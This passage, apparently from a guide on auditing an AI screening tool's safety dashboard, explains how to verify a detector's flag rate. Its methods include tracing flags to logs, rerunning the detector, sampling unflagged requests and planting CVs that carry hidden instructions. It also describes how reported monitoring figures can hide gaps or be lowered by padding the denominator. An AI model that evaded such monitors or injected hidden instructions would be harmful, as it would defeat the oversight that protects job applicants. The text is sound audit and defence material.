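| Trace the figure to logs | Match the firm's request numbers with the developer's list | Follow flags from the detector's raw output to the dashboard |
| Recompute it | Repeat the division | Run the same detector version again on stored requests |
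| Review unflagged cases | Read a random sample | Select cases that scored just below the threshold |
| Insert known test cases | Submit marked CVs with hidden instructions | See which ones the detector flagged |
| Check coverage | Compare counts by day, host and region | Find out why the monitor skipped some traffic |

The developer confirms that the rate is flagged requests divided by checked requests, and sends a list of 1,020 flags and a count of 935,500 checked requests. Dividing the two gives 0.109%, which matches the dashboard. But the firm's own logs contain one million requests for March. The auditor sorts both sets of records by date and finds that the developer's have nothing for 14 and 15 March.

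The flag rate did not reveal the gap, because the number of flags and the number of checked requests fell together. At the usual rate, the two missing days would have produced about 70 flags, around six of them for harmful requests. The developer can still run the detector on the requests from those days if it has kept them. With a 30-day retention limit, it will start deleting them on 13 April, so an auditor who arrived in May would find the gap too late to fill it.

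Repeating the division takes a minute but catches only arithmetic errors. Rerunning the detector is a much stronger test. If the assessor runs supposedly the same version on the 1,020 flagged requests and it flags only 700, somebody has probably changed the detector or its threshold without changing the version label.

The auditor then reads a random sample of 2,000 of the 934,480 unflagged requests and finds none harmful. By the rule of three, up to about 1,400 of the unflagged requests could still be harmful, so the sample can't confirm a claim that the detector catches 90% of harmful requests. But it could have refuted the claim, because three harmful requests in the sample would have suggested about 1,400 among the unflagged requests, many times more than the detector had caught.

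Planted CVs test the detector and everything between it and the dashboard. Suppose the firm submits 200 of them on a day when it would normally expect 36 flags. The assessor sees in the raw output that the detector flagged 180 of the planted CVs, so the dashboard should show about 216 flags, but it shows 156. About 60 flags were lost on the way, perhaps because the software drops any that arrive after midnight. Without the assessor, the firm would see only 120 extra flags and wrongly conclude that the detector catches 60% of hidden instructions.

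The developer has to approve the test, but the staff who run the monitor should not know the date, since they might watch it more closely that day. Someone on the assurance side could approve it. The firm should also mark the planted CVs so that the developer can exclude them from the month's total. Otherwise they would raise it by about a sixth.

The auditor can now report that the March rate is correct for 29 days, that no figure exists for the other two, and that the dashboard loses some flags. The detection rate is well supported only for the kinds of hidden instructions the firm planted.

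### Failures that a correct figure can hide

A developer can lower its reported flag rate without making the system safer. Suppose it starts counting automatic status checks in the denominator, raising it from 1 million to 1.5 million. The same 1,090 flags now give a rate of 0.073% instead of 0.109%, which appears on the dashboard as an improvement of a third. An auditor should therefore plot the numerator and denominator separately. If the denominator jumps while the firm's own traffic stays level, the auditor has good reason to ask for the definition again.

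Alerts can go unread even when the developer sends them correctly. A developer might send 24 alerts in a year to a mailbox whose owner left in February. An auditor should check when each alert was sent, when somebody opened it, and what action followed, if any. An unread alert may put the firm in a worse legal position than no alert, because it is evidence that the developer warned the firm. The contract should require two contacts for alerts and a second attempt if neither confirms receipt.

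Contracts can also shift responsibility to a customer without providing the evidence needed to fulfill it. A developer might offer a dashboard "for information only" while its terms make the customer responsible for detecting harmful outputs. If the dashboard shows a weekly percentage but no request numbers, the customer can see that something is wrong but can't find the affected applicants. After an incident, the developer could still point out that the customer had access to the data.

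The firm can test for this by listing each of its contractual duties alongside the data it would need, how soon it would need it, and who holds it. If the firm must report faulty scores within 15 days but has to ask for request numbers and wait 14 days to get them, it has one day left to investigate. It should then negotiate for faster data or a narrower duty. Such a shift is sometimes harder to notice than a missing dashboard, because the developer appears to be sharing more.

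### Who should carry out the audit

Research on auditing supports giving some of this work to outsiders, but offers little guidance on checking a dashboard figure step by step. In a review of the research, *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) concludes that an audit's value for accountability depends on the auditor's independence, access and methods. An internal audit can be valuable if the unit doing it has enough power and independence. Diakopoulos would call a product team's check of its own work an "evaluation" or "assurance" exercise.

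The review treats the ability to send inputs and observe outputs as the minimum level of access. Deeper access can include the model's weights, training procedures and source code, or the data and wider circumstances behind the system. Which access is useful depends on what the assessor is checking. Having the weights helps an assessor test whether further training would undo a model's safeguards. The weights are nearly useless for checking a flag rate, which requires the detector, the logs and the code that counts the flags.

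Diakopoulos adds that an auditor may need access to several companies, because one company builds on another's model. A full audit of the screening tool would need the employers' hiring records as well as the developer's logs.

Payment is a harder problem, because an assessor that hopes to keep a developer as a client has a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, has an appendix on the risks of "auditee pays" models and the alternatives. METR and Transluce avoid part of the problem by taking no fee from the developers they assess, but unpaid assessors are unlikely to check hundreds of customer figures every month.

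Customers could pay for the shared report through a common fund and choose the assessor themselves. The assessor would still not be fully independent, because the developer would control access. A contract for several years, which the developer could end only for serious misconduct, would protect the assessor's independence better than one renewed each year. The report should disclose who paid for it and who chose the assessor.

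*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes levels of assurance, which would help customers judge how much they can conclude from a given audit. A one-week document review and a three-month examination of logs may both end in a favourable opinion, but only the log examination could have found the two missing days in March.

Diakopoulos emphasises that even a very good audit produces only information. Someone else has to act on it, so the contract should set deadlines for responding to bad findings. For example, the developer might have ten working days to correct a figure and tell every customer who received it, and the firm might have two days to decide whether recruiters should read the applications themselves.
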